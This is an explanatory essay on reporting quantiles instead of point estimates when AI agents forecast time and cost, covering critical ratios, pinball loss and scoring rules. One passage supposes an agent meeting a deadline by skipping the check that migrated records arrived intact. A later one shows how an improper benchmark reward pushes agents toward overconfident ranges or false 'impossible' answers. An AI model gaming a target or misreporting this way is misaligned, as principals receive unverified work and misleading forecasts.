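# Reporting quantiles rather than point estimates when AI agents plan for people

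## Estimates, targets and quantiles

Anyone who plans work for someone else has to estimate how long it will take, what it will cost and how likely it is to fail. Planners usually give a point estimate, a single number for an uncertain quantity. People now ask for the same from AI agents, which plan and carry out work in several steps. Engineers and finance ministries often prefer quantiles, values that the outcome stays at or below with a stated probability. Quantiles let the person who will bear the consequences of a mistake decide how much risk to take. A planner who gives a point estimate has usually made that choice already, often without noticing.

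Suppose two organisations with similar records each ask an agent how long it will take to move them from an old database to a new one, and the agent tells both "10 days". Each organisation is a principal, meaning the person or organisation that the agent plans for and that bears the consequences of error. The first is a retailer that makes most of its annual sales in one weekend and cannot take orders while its records are half moved. It starts the migration ten days before that weekend. The second is a research group with an old archive. It asks a contractor to begin indexing the new database on day 11, and the contractor has other work to do if the migration runs late. Both have accepted the same chance of running late, though the retailer could lose a season's revenue and the research group almost nothing. The quantile that suits a principal depends on how much it would lose from an overrun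 compared with setting aside time it doesn't use, and the agent knows neither amount unless someone supplies it.

### What "10 days" could mean

Suppose also that the agent has judged the job correctly, and that the duration follows a lognormal distribution, one in which the logarithm of the duration follows the familiar bell curve. The median is 10 days and the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.6. That gives these values:

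| Value | Days | Chance of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|
| P10 | 4.6 | 10% |
| Mode (the single most likely duration) | 7.0 | 27% |
| Median, or P50 | 10.0 | 50% |
| Mean (the average over many such migrations) | 12.0 | 62% |
| P80 | 16.6 | 80% |
| P90 | 21.6 | 90% |
| P95 | 26.8 | 95% |

An honest agent could give 7, 10 or 12 days as its estimate, depending on whether it reports the mode, median or mean. A principal who hears "10 days" and knows the spread, but not which of these the agent meant, can't tell how likely a late finish is. The chance is 38% if 10 days is the mean, 50% if it is the median and 73% if it is the mode.

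The values also serve different purposes. A firm paying for fifty such migrations should budget by the mean, about 600 days in all, because the few very long ones raise the total. If it budgeted by the median, it would set aside 500 days and fall about 100 short on average. The mean is of little help in setting a single deadline. In *How to think about task estimation*, the blogger drmaciver gives the example of tossing a coin once a day, starting today, until it comes up heads. The most likely duration is zero days and the mean is one day, but a promise to finish within two days will be broken one time in eight, and 99% confidence requires allowing close to a week. drmaciver therefore responds to any request for an estimate by asking why the person wants to know.

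Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that a request for a point forecast means little unless it specifies either the feature to report, such as the mean or a particular quantile, or the penalty for error. If forecasters know the penalty, they can work out the best number to give. Otherwise, different forecasters may report different features of the same beliefs.

In *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen paid 42 software companies to estimate the effort that two systems would need, and asked how likely the real effort was to exceed their estimate. For the more complex system, 36% of the companies put that probability above 80%, so they expected to exceed their own estimate, while 13% put it at 40% or lower. Only seven of the 42 had written down what kind of estimate they were giving. Jørgensen then asked 423 developers who had just estimated four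 tasks what they had meant by their estimates. Of these, 37% meant the effort needed if nothing much went wrong, 27% meant the most likely effort, and only 5% meant the median. Another 22% could not say or had something else in mind, and the answers varied widely even within single companies.

Tests of AI agents can also leave the type of estimate unspecified. In *AgentTime*, a benchmark of how well agents judge and control their own running time, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked each agent how long a task would take, in minutes, as a single number. The prompt does not specify whether that number should be the mode, median or mean, so some of the measured error may come from how an agent interpreted the question.

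### How to read a P80

A P80 of 16.6 days means that, of many migrations with prospects like this one, four in five would finish within 16.6 days. Half would finish within 10 days, so the P80 is not a prediction of how long this migration will take. It is also not a maximum, since one in five would take longer. Of those, half would run past the P90 of 21.6 days, and the average duration would be about 24 days.

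The example assumes that the migration eventually succeeds. Failure either happens or doesn't, so the agent should give a single probability for it. If the job had a 10% chance of never working, and the quantiles covered only the successful cases, the chance of having the records moved by day 16.6 would be 72% (90% of 80%), not 80%.

Public bodies have worked with these levels for years. Under the Australian Department of Finance's *Defining P50 and P80*, government entities must submit a P50 cost at the first stage of approval for capital works and a P80 cost at the second. In the department's own example, the base estimate, with no contingency added, is only a P15. *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, gives a similar example, in which a point estimate of $2.47 billion for an air vehicle had about a 15% chance of being enough and a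 50% chance required $2.61 billion. The point estimate alone could not show that adding 6% to the budget would raise the chance of staying within it from about 15% to 50%.

Two quantiles form a prediction interval, a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome. The P10 and P90 of the migration give an 80% interval of 4.6 to 21.6 days. O'Reilly's *Appendix C. Software Estimation Tips* advises planners to avoid phrases such as "90% confident" unless they have derived the figure quantitatively. The usual check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If an agent gives 80% intervals for fifty migrations, about forty should end inside them. An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. A single migration is weak evidence about calibration, because a well-calibrated agent could give a P90 of 21.6 days for one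 that takes 25.

Sharpness is the narrowness of the intervals. Another agent that gave 8 to 12 days as its 80% interval for the same job would look much more useful, because its interval is 4 days wide instead of 17, but only 26% of outcomes would fall inside it. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore advise forecasters to be as sharp as they can while staying calibrated. They also show why calibration alone is not enough. A weather forecaster who ignores today's sky and issues the long-run spread every day can match the observed frequencies. An agent that answered "4.6 to 21.6 days" for every migration, regardless of size, could do the same if that were the spread across all of them.

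### Forecast, target and commitment

A quantile is part of a forecast, a statement of what will probably happen, and nobody should adjust it to suit their wishes. The target is the deadline or budget that the principal chooses after seeing the forecast. A commitment is a promise to somebody else. The retailer might set day 22, just past the P90, as its target and promise its suppliers day 27. In *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, McConnell makes similar distinctions and notes that a commitment may be more cautious or more aggressive than the estimate. He uses "target" more loosely, for any desirable business objective, achievable or not, such as having a version to demonstrate at a trade show in May.

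A single number can't reliably serve as an estimate, a target and a quantile at once. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005), in *Software effort estimation terminology*, followed projects at a Norwegian software organisation and asked planners to record the "most likely effort". Many had added a reserve without saying so, or worked back from the price agreed with the customer. Projects whose estimates really were of the most likely effort overran by 11% on average, while those whose estimates included a reserve came in 8% under. When the researchers removed the reserve, the second group had also overrun, by about 10%. The two groups of planners were equally good at forecasting, but the original records made those who added a reserve look more careful.

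The confusion can spread to the press and politicians. Two of the same researchers had helped with a survey comparing the actual effort of Norwegian IT projects with the contractors' most likely effort, which found larger deviations in government projects. A national newspaper reported this on its front page as yearly overruns of 6 billion kroner, and members of parliament cited it as evidence of waste. But nobody had studied the budgets, which typically include a reserve on top of the most likely effort. Grimstad and colleagues found that only one of the eight textbooks and two of the 23 research papers they reviewed used "effort estimate" clearly.

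A team can also meet an estimate by doing less of the work. One of the three had been solution architect on a project with an immovable deadline. The project fell two weeks behind, and the team delivered on time by cutting the testing, so the estimate looked accurate from outside. An agent held to day 10 could similarly finish the migration on time by skipping the check that every record arrived intact.

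### Why the long tail is on the right

A migration takes at least as long as the machines need to copy the data, but there is no comparable limit on how long a corrupted table or a missing password can delay it. Setbacks also multiply, because a late fault forces a rerun of much of the earlier work, and each rerun takes longer on a larger database. The product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, so the example uses one. Its P90 is 11.6 days above the median and its P10 only 5.4 days below, so a symmetric range such as "10 days, give or take a week" would describe the risk badly.

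Jørgensen found such a tail towards overruns among 42 completed Norwegian software projects. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found a heavy right tail in AI agents' average cost per problem. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, they ran eight models on 500 software problems and counted tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and that providers bill for. In the expensive runs, the agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. The models generally used more tokens on problems that none of them solved than on those that all of them solved. Bai and colleagues suspect that the models cannot reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop.

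People's estimates also tend to be optimistic. Kahneman and Tversky named the "planning fallacy", the belief that one's own project will go to plan even though similar projects have mostly run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would submit their theses. The average best estimate was 33.9 days and the average actual time was 55.5, leaving out four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Only 29.7% met their best estimate. That figure alone is weak evidence of bias, since an unbiased person who reported the mode in the migration example would meet it just 27% of the time. Stronger evidence is that only 48.7% finished by the date they had given for everything going as poorly as it possibly could. Buehler and colleagues trace the error to an inside view, in which people imagine how this task will unfold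 and neglect how long earlier ones took. Observers, who rely more on past cases, overestimated other people's times. *Do You See What You Mean?* (2022), a review by Koval and Jansen, reports that attempts to correct the bias have had mixed results. Koval and Jansen add that asking for one precise value for an uncertain event may itself confuse people. Agents do not simply inherit the bias, since most of their forecasts of their own running time in *AgentTime* were too high.

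### What inquiry can remove and what it cannot

Part of the spread in the migration example comes from things the agent could still learn by counting the tables, reading the old system's documentation or copying a sample. The UK government's *cost estimating guidance* for major projects relies on this kind of learning when it calls for cost estimates as ranges that narrow as the project develops.

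Another part of the uncertainty would remain even if the agent knew everything about the database, because the same agent does the same task differently each time. Bai and colleagues ran each problem four times, and the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, total tokens differed by a factor of 30. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), agents repeated each task ten times from the same prompt and code, and the run with the most input tokens typically used around 2.5 times as many as the run with the fewest. The quality of the results also varies between runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the average scores of six pairings of agent and model were within 0.0095 of one another, while the runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, so chance variation in a single run could affect the score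 more than the choice of agent.

If run-to-run variation is lognormal, a factor of 2 between the highest and lowest of four runs and a factor of 2.5 between the highest and lowest of ten both point to a log standard deviation of about 0.3. Those figures are for tokens, and days may vary differently. If the same variation applies to the migration's duration, even a perfectly informed agent could reduce the log standard deviation of its forecast only from 0.6 to 0.3. With the median still at 10 days, the 80% interval would shrink from 4.6–21.6 days to 6.8–14.7, and the P80 would fall from 16.6 days to 12.9. The median would probably change too, because the agent might equally well find that the migration is a six-day job or an eighteen-day one.

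## How the costs of overrun and delay fix the best target

The best target depends on the agent's forecast and on two costs. Let *a* be the cost of each day the migration runs past the target, and *b* the cost of each day it finishes early, leaving reserved time idle. If *a* and *b* differ, the principal has an asymmetric loss. If both are constant from day to day, the target with the lowest average cost is the forecast's quantile at the critical ratio, a/(a + b).

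### Deriving the critical ratio

Suppose the principal has pencilled in day *t* and wonders whether to move the target an hour later. Write F(t) for the probability that the migration finishes by day *t*. With probability 1 − F(t) it is still running then, and the change saves an hour of overrun, at rate *a*. With probability F(t) it has already finished, and the change adds an idle hour, at rate *b*. Moving the target later pays as long as a × (1 − F(t)) is larger than b × F(t). The best target is where the two are equal:

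a × (1 − F(t)) = b × F(t), which gives F(t) = a/(a + b).

Calculus gives the same answer. If X is the duration, the expected cost of target *t* is

C(t) = a × E[max(X − t, 0)] + b × E[max(t − X, 0)],

where E means the average over possible durations. The slope of this curve is (a + b) × F(t) − a. It is negative for early targets, zero where F(t) equals the critical ratio and positive after that, so the curve falls to a single low point and then rises. The derivation assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. Doubling both costs doubles the expected cost but leaves the target where it was.

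Working out *a* takes some care. Suppose the principal must reserve temporary servers in advance at $1,000 a day, and any extra days cost $5,000 each. A day that the migration needs costs at least $1,000 either way, so failing to reserve it adds only $4,000, which is *a*. An unused day wastes the full $1,000, which is *b*. The critical ratio is then 0.8, so the best target is the P80, 16.6 days.

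### The migration in dollars

The candidates from the forecast compare as follows under those two costs. The averages include migrations with no overrun or no idle time.

| Target | Days | Average overrun (days) | Average idle time (days) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 7.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | $22,700 |
| Median | 10.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 | $16,500 |
| Mean | 12.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | $14,100 |
| P80 | 16.6 | 1.5 | 6.1 | $12,200 |
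| P90 | 21.6 | 0.8 | 10.4 | $13,600 |
| P95 | 26.8 | 0.4 | 15.3 | $17,000 |

A principal who targets the median pays about $4,300 more on average than one who targets the P80. Targeting the P95 is too cautious and costs slightly more than targeting the median.

Now suppose reserved days cost $4,000 and extra days still cost $5,000. This swaps the two costs, so *a* is $1,000, *b* is $4,000 and the critical ratio is 0.2. The best target is now the P20, 6.0 days, even though the migration has a four-in-five chance of overrunning it. Its expected cost is about $7,500, compared with $10,600 for the median and $26,000 for the P80. An agent that added a safety margin out of habit could more than triple this principal's expected cost.

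The formula also gives the ratio of costs that any target implies. The median is the best target if an overrun day and an idle day cost the same. The mean of this distribution is best if an overrun day costs 1.6 times as much as an idle day, and the mode is best if an idle day costs 2.6 times as much as an overrun day. The P80 budget that the Australian government requires at its second stage of approval is the cheapest choice if a dollar of shortfall costs four times as much as an idle dollar.

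Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla (2008), in *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model*, applied this reverse reading to a hospital that reserved operating-room time for heart surgery. From 258 operations, they estimated how durations depended on the patient and the procedure, using a lognormal distribution with a minimum length. They worked out which costs would make the hospital's reservations optimal. In the median case, the hospital behaved as if an idle minute cost 1.79 times as much as a minute of overrun, or 1.56 times in a second version of the model. Those ratios correspond to reserving about the P36 and P39 durations, respectively.

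This result was surprising because earlier work on operating rooms had assumed that overruns cost more than idle time, as overtime pay is higher than regular pay. Olivares and colleagues suspected that the forecasts themselves were too low. Operations with several procedures overran 75% of the time and those with a single procedure about 60%, which suggests overconfidence about the harder cases. A short reservation may therefore reflect a dislike of idle rooms or an optimistic forecast. The reserved time alone isn't enough to tell which, but the hospital could have checked if it had also recorded the forecast quantiles.

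### The newsvendor and the pinball loss

Economists and operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller loses the purchase cost of each unsold paper and the profit on each missed sale, so the best order is a quantile of demand. *Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) traces solutions of this kind back at least to 1888, when the economist Francis Edgeworth was working out how much cash a bank should hold against withdrawals.

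Statisticians usually divide the cost by a + b, which leaves a penalty that depends only on the level of the quantile. Write τ for that level. For a reported value *t* and an outcome *x*, the pinball loss is

- τ × (x − t) if the outcome is above the reported value
- (1 − τ) × (t − x) if it is below.

Plotted against the error, the pinball loss forms a lopsided V. At level 0.8, each day of overrun adds 0.8 to the loss and each idle day adds 0.2. With a target of 16.6 days, a migration that takes 20 days has a loss of about 2.7, and multiplying by a + b, or $5,000, gives the cost of about $13,700. The loss is smallest on average when the reported value is the true quantile, so it can also be used to score forecasts.

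An agent can also use pinball loss to estimate quantiles from past cases. If a principal has records of many similar migrations, the number that minimises total pinball loss at level 0.8 is the P80 of the recorded durations. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, replaced that single number with a linear formula based on known features of each case. An agent could fit the P80 of duration to the number of tables and the size of the database, and about 80% of the past migrations would have taken no longer than the formula gives. The method doesn't require durations to be lognormal, or their spread to be the same for small and large databases. Researchers had fitted medians this way since the 18th century, but Koenker knew of nobody before the 1970s who had thought other quantiles worth fitting.

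### Which losses make a quantile the best choice

Real costs are rarely the same every day. Keeping two databases running, for example, might cost more each day as the copy grows. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) shows that the result also covers costs like these. Let g be any scale that never decreases as the duration rises, such as the total bill for running both databases for that long. If an overrun costs τ × (g(x) − g(t)) and an early finish costs (1 − τ) × (g(t) − g(x)), the quantile at level τ is optimal. Losses of this form are called generalised piecewise linear. Changing the scale stretches some durations more than others but keeps them in the same order, so the migration at the 80th percentile is the same whether the principal counts in days or in accumulated dollars.

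Conversely, any reasonably smooth loss that makes the τ-quantile optimal for every possible distribution must be generalised piecewise linear. Gneiting credits versions of this result to Thomson, Saerens and Komunjer.

Gneiting's *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors* uses wind power to argue that such losses are realistic. The energy from a wind farm rises with the cube of the wind speed up to a cap. If the operator forecasts too little wind, it must sell the surplus energy at a loss, and if it forecasts too much, it must buy the shortfall on the spot market. The cost is far from linear in wind speed, but the best forecast of wind speed is still a quantile.

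When each additional day of overrun costs more than the last, the best quantile to target depends on how long the forecast's tail is. Suppose an idle day costs $1,000 and an overrun of *n* days costs $500 × n², so that two days late costs $2,000 and ten days late costs $50,000. For the migration as forecast, the best target is about 20.8 days, the P89. If the agent could narrow the log standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.3, the best target with the same costs would be about 11.9 days, which is only the P72 of the narrower distribution. A principal with these costs therefore can't choose a level in advance and ask for that quantile alone.

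The mean minimizes expected squared loss, where the loss is the square of the error in days. The expected loss has slope 2 × (t − E[X]), which is zero when *t* equals the average duration. Squared loss treats ten days early and ten days late as equally bad, and a ten-day error as a hundred times as bad as a one-day error. Other losses also make the mean optimal, but Gneiting notes that squared error and its multiples are the only ones that depend solely on the difference between forecast and outcome. A statistical model fitted by least squares therefore estimates a mean, whatever the principal's costs.

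### When one quantile is not enough

The retailer's busiest weekend is a hard deadline for its migration, because the loss from running into it is about the same whether the job needs one more day or five. The retailer should therefore ask for the probability of finishing in time, which is 50% if the migration starts ten days before the weekend and 88% if it starts twenty days before. If the retailer had only the P80, it would know only that starting twenty days before gives it a better than 80% chance.

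The retailer can also use the probability to decide when to start. Suppose missing the weekend costs $100,000 and each day of finishing early costs $1,000. Let F(t) be the probability of finishing within *t* days and f(t) its density. Adding a day to the lead time lowers the expected cost of missing the weekend by about $100,000 × f(t) and raises the expected cost of finishing early by about $1,000 × F(t), so the best lead time is where the two are equal. For this migration that is about 24 days, the P93, with an expected cost of $19,900. Allowing only the P80 of 16.6 days would raise the expected cost to $26,100. With the narrower log standard deviation of 0.3, the best lead time would be about 18 days, the P98, so the best percentile again depends on the spread of the forecast as well as the costs.

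A quantile does not change when the outcomes beyond it get worse. Suppose that in the worst 5% of cases the backup is corrupted and the migration takes 100 days. The P50, P80 and P90 stay the same. With constant daily costs, the best target is still the P80, but its expected cost rises from $12,200 to $25,200. A principal who saw only the quantiles would choose the right deadline but might wrongly go ahead with the job.

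Conditional value at risk, also called expected shortfall, fills this gap. At the 80% level, it is the average duration of the worst fifth of cases. For the original migration it is 24 days, and with the corrupted backups it rises to 40. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes, in the context of finance, that expected shortfall depends on how severe the losses beyond the quantile are. When daily costs are constant, the expected cost of the best target is *b* times the difference between the conditional value at risk at the critical ratio and the mean. For the original migration that is $1,000 × (24.2 − 12.0), or about $12,200.

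Gneiting proved, however, that conditional value at risk is not elicitable. A feature of a distribution is elicitable if some loss function is smallest on average only when the forecaster reports that feature. Means and quantiles are elicitable, and so is the probability of meeting a deadline, because it is the mean of a variable that equals 1 if the job finishes in time and 0 otherwise.

No loss function can make the average of the worst fifth of cases the best report in every situation. Suppose job A always takes 20 days, while job B takes 10 days with probability 90% and 30 days with probability 10%. The worst fifth of cases averages 20 days for both jobs, since for B it is half 30s and half 10s. If a loss function made 20 the best report for each job, 20 would also be the best report before a coin toss that decides which job the agent gets. But the worst fifth of the combined cases consists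 of 5 percentage points at 30 days and 15 at 20 days, so the correct report before the toss is 22.5 days.

The solution is to ask for both the quantile and the expected shortfall. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give loss functions that are smallest on average when a forecaster reports both correctly. One part of the loss scores the quantile alone, and the other depends on both numbers and can't be separated into a term for each. Once the quantile is known, the expected shortfall is the mean of the outcomes beyond it, and means are elicitable. *A Joint Quantile and Expected Shortfall Regression Framework* (2017) extends the approach to regression, so that both numbers can depend on the features of a job. An agent asked about ruinous outcomes in the tail should therefore give the P80 and the average of the worst fifth of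 outcomes.

**Time and cost that move together.** A principal may want both a deadline and a budget. If the agent gives a P80 for each, the chance of meeting both can be anywhere from 60% to 80%. It is 64% if time and cost are independent and 80% if they always rise and fall together. If both are lognormal and their logarithms have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 69%. The two quantiles alone don't show which case applies. Gneiting notes that means extend easily to several quantities at once but quantiles do not, and that statisticians have proposed several competing definitions. If the principal can put a price on delay, it is simpler to add the cost of delay to the bill for each possible outcome and choose the plan with the lowest expected total.

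The daily cost of an overrun may depend on why the job is late. Suppose an ordinary delay costs $2,000 a day, a corrupted database costs $8,000 a day, and nearly all migrations that run past the target have a corrupted database. The derivation of the critical ratio still holds, but *a* must be the average daily cost in the late cases, which is close to $8,000. If an idle day costs $1,000, the best target is about the P89. Using the average cost over all migrations would set the target too early.

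### Misjudging the costs

Principals seldom know their costs exactly, particularly the cost of annoying a customer or losing a reputation for punctuality. For example, an overrun day might actually cost $4,000 and an idle day $1,000, but the principal might choose a target using the wrong ratio of the two.

| Ratio the principal assumes | Resulting target | Expected cost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
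| 1 to 4 | P20, 6.0 days | $25,300 | 107% |
| 1 to 1 | P50, 10.0 days | $16,500 | 35% |
| 2 to 1 | P67, 12.9 days | $13,300 | 9% |
| 3 to 1 | P75, 15.0 days | $12,400 | 2% |
| 4 to 1 (correct) | P80, 16.6 days | $12,200 | none |
| 8 to 1 | P89, 20.8 days | $13,300 | 8% |
| 16 to 1 | P94, 25.6 days | $16,100 | 31% |

Misjudging the ratio of a late day's cost to an idle day's by a factor of two, in either direction, adds less than a tenth to the expected cost, because the cost curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. A target one day off adds only about $70. Ignoring the difference between late and idle days and using the median adds about a third to the expected cost, and reversing which is worse more than doubles it, so even a rough estimate of the ratio is worth having.

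Khanra and Soman (2013) were more pessimistic in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Newsboy Model*. They derived an exact formula for the extra cost of a wrong order and applied it to normally distributed demand with a standard deviation of a quarter of the mean. At a critical ratio of 0.75, ordering 20% too much raised the expected cost by 34%, and ordering 20% too little raised it by 50%. In the standard model for reordering stock, errors of that size raise the cost by only about 2%.

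The difference comes mainly from the spread. When demand is fairly predictable, the best order leaves little expected cost, and a 20% error is large compared with the remaining uncertainty. The migration is much harder to predict, so a target 20% later than the P80 adds only 5% to its expected cost, and one 20% earlier adds 7%. Khanra and Soman found the model most sensitive to such errors when demand varies little. A principal should therefore take more care over the exact target for a routine, well-understood job, although less money is usually at stake.

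Their analysis also explains why setting the target too early is worse here than setting it too late by the same amount. Beyond the P80, each later day is less likely to be the day the migration finishes, so moving the target later changes the chance of meeting it less than moving it earlier by the same number of days. A principal choosing between two targets equally far from the P80 should therefore choose the later one.

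Forecast errors also raise costs. An agent that believed the log standard deviation was 0.3 when it was really 0.6 would report 12.9 days as the P80. A principal who knew the costs of overrun and delay perfectly and followed that report would incur a total cost about 9% higher than necessary. Using a correct forecast but assuming half the true cost ratio would raise the total by roughly the same amount.

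## How to score a planner's quantiles

Once enough jobs have finished, a principal can check coverage, which is how often the outcome fell within the range given by the agent's quantiles. An agent can pass this check with useless answers, such as "between 0 and 10,000 days" for every migration. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) make the same point about infinitely wide ranges in *QuantSightBench*, a test of numerical forecasts by language models. Requiring exactly 80% coverage doesn't help, because the agent could give the 10,000-day range for four jobs in five and "under a minute" for the fifth.

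A useful score must reward narrow ranges without giving the agent a reason to report ranges narrower than it believes they should be. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the distribution it believes. They treat higher scores as better, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats lower scores as better, and the proper scores below follow that convention.

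### Scores for quantiles, intervals and whole distributions

An evaluator can score a whole set of quantiles by their average pinball loss. For *n* jobs with quantiles at *m* levels each, it is

(1/nm) × the sum of ρ(q, x) over all jobs and levels,

where ρ(q, x) is the pinball loss as before: τ for each day the outcome *x* runs past the quantile *q*, or 1 − τ for each day it falls short. Suppose the migration takes 20 days. The P50 of 10 days has a loss of 0.5 × 10 = 5.0, the P80 of 16.6 days a loss of 0.8 × 3.4 = 2.7, and the P90 of 21.6 days a loss of 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.2. The average is 2.6 days. An agent that answered "10 days" at all three levels would average 7.3.

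For a prediction interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score, or Winkler score, is

(u − l) + (2/α) × the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval.

An 80% interval has α = 0.2, so each day outside it adds 10 points to the score. The migration's interval of 4.6 to 21.6 days scores 17 if the job takes 20 days and 17 + 10 × 3.4 = 51 if it takes 25. The overconfident interval of 8 to 12 days scores 4 when the job takes 10 days, but 84 when it takes 20. Over many such migrations, the wider interval averages 26 and the overconfident one 41. The interval score is the sum of the two endpoints' pinball losses, multiplied by 2/α.

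The agent must know which 80% interval to give. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, show that the Winkler score works for the central interval, which runs from the P10 to the P90. They also prove that, for the kinds of distribution that matter in practice, no score can make the shortest 80% interval the best report every time. For the migration, the shortest interval runs from 2.8 to 17.2 days. This is 2.5 days narrower than the central interval, but 18% of migrations would run past its upper end and only 2% would finish before its lower end. A principal who asks for "the tightest range you are 80% sure of" is therefore asking for an interval that nobody can score properly and whose upper end is well below the P90.

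The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges a whole distribution. If F(z) is the forecast probability of finishing by day *z*, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ x])² dz,

where 1[z ≥ x] is 0 before the day the job actually finishes and 1 from then on. Suppose an agent simplifies its forecast to three possibilities: 6 days with probability 40%, 12 days with probability 40% and 24 days with probability 20%. The job takes 20 days. Between days 6 and 12 the forecast probability is 0.4 and the truth is 0, which adds 0.4² × 6 = 0.96. Between days 12 and 20 it adds 0.8² × 8 = 5.12. Between days 20 and 24 the truth is 1 and the forecast 0.8, which adds 0.2² × 4 = 0.16. The CRPS is 6.2 days, close to the 6.1 of the full lognormal forecast.

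The CRPS of a single number is its absolute error, so point estimates and distributions can be compared on the same scale. A point estimate of 10 days would score 10 for this job. Over many migrations, its score would average 5.4 days, compared with 3.9 for the correct distribution.

The CRPS equals twice the pinball loss averaged over every level from 0 to 1, so a modest set of quantiles can approximate it. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) describe one such approximation, the weighted interval score, in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub in the United States collected 23 quantiles per forecast for this purpose, and *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the score the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting.

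The CRPS penalizes a forecast only slightly for omitting a rare disaster. In the version of the migration where the worst 5% of cases end in a corrupted backup and last 100 days, a forecast that included this risk would have an average CRPS of about 7.0 days, and one that omitted it about 7.1. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, penalizes such omissions far more severely, and without limit if the forecast gave the outcome zero probability. But as Bracher and colleagues point out, it can't be computed from quantiles alone. It also ignores distance, so a forecast that is wrong by a day can be penalized as much as one that is wrong by a month. For rare disasters, the joint score for a quantile and its expected shortfall is a better choice.

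The probability of failure needs its own score. The usual choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where failure is 1 and success is 0. An agent that gives a 10% chance of failure scores 0.01 if the migration works and 0.81 if it doesn't.

### Jobs of different sizes

When a set of jobs varies widely in length, a few long ones can dominate any average score measured in days. Bracher and colleagues found the same with long-range epidemic forecasts and suggest looking at each horizon separately. Qin and Andriushchenko, whose questions had answers ranging from fractions to hundreds of thousands, instead took logarithms of the endpoints and outcomes before applying the Winkler score. The score stays proper because taking logarithms preserves quantiles. It also distinguished models with similar coverage. GPT-5.1's 90% intervals contained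 74.6% of outcomes and GPT-5.4's contained 75.3%, but GPT-5.1's Winkler score on the log scale was clearly better.

Scoring quantiles on the logarithm of duration penalizes an error by a factor of two equally for a ten-minute job and a ten-day job. That is reasonable for comparing skill, but an error of days matters more to the principal than an error of minutes, so the score on unlogged durations is closer to the harm that forecast errors do.

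Dividing the error by the outcome changes the best answer, even though it looks like a simpler remedy and percentage error is common in business. For the migration, the estimate that minimises the average percentage error is 7.0 days, the same as the mode. If the evaluator divides by the estimate instead, the best answer becomes 14.3 days. Jørgensen (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates*, observes that the number that minimises percentage error matches no common meaning of an effort estimate.

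Gneiting shows how misleading an error measure can be when it doesn't match the quantity being forecast. He simulated a volatile asset price and three forecasters: a statistician who knew the process and reported the true mean each day, an optimist who always said 5, and a pessimist who always said 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician had the lowest squared error, which is a suitable measure for a mean. The pessimist had the lowest absolute and percentage errors, and the optimist did best when the error was divided by the forecast. An evaluator who used one of the last three measures without telling the forecasters would have ranked a constant forecast above the statistician's.

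### A score that pays for overconfidence

The same danger exists for ranges. Lin, Wang and colleagues, in *BAGEN*, asked agents partway through a task how many more tokens, or how much more money, time or storage, they would need. For a range from *l* to *u* and a true remainder *x*, the score for a task that eventually succeeded was

1[l ≤ x ≤ u] × max(0, 1 − (u − l)/x).

A range that misses the outcome scores 0, and one that contains it scores higher the narrower it is relative to the outcome, up to a perfect score of 1. This formula is not proper, as the migration example shows.

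| Range reported | Days | Share of outcomes inside | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P10 to P90 | 4.6 to 21.6 | 80% | 0.01 |
| P25 to P75 | 6.7 to 15.0 | 50% | 0.09 |
| Range with the best average score | 7.8 to 12.5 | 30% | 0.16 |

The honest 80% interval is 17 days wide, so it scores nothing when the migration takes less than 17 days, even though most of those outcomes fall inside it. An agent that knew the distribution perfectly and wanted the highest score would give a range that misses 70% of the time.

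A low hit rate under this score therefore doesn't prove overconfidence. The hit rate that earns the highest score also depends on how predictable the job is. If the log standard deviation were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the highest-scoring range would contain about 54% of outcomes. A model that Lin and colleagues trained with this score as part of its reward had a hit rate of 47%, which may reflect poor forecasting or may be close to what the reward encouraged.

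The models without such training never saw the formula. They were told to make the range as tight as possible while still covering the true value, but were given no confidence level. One model could reasonably aim for 50% and another for 95%, so their hit rates can't be checked against a stated probability. The direction of the misses is better evidence. In the migration example, the highest-scoring range leaves roughly equal shares of outcomes above and below it, so the formula doesn't explain why the agents underestimated what they still needed much more often than they overestimated it.

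The training reward also makes an agent's judgement of whether a task is feasible depend on how predictable the task's length is, and the two should be separate. It gave 1.8 times the score for a range on a task that succeeded, and 0.2 for correctly answering "impossible" on one that did not. An agent maximising this reward should answer "impossible" when the chance of success is below about 41% with the migration's spread, or below about 27% with the narrower spread. It could therefore call one job feasible and another impossible when both had a 35% chance of success, only because the first job's length was more predictable.

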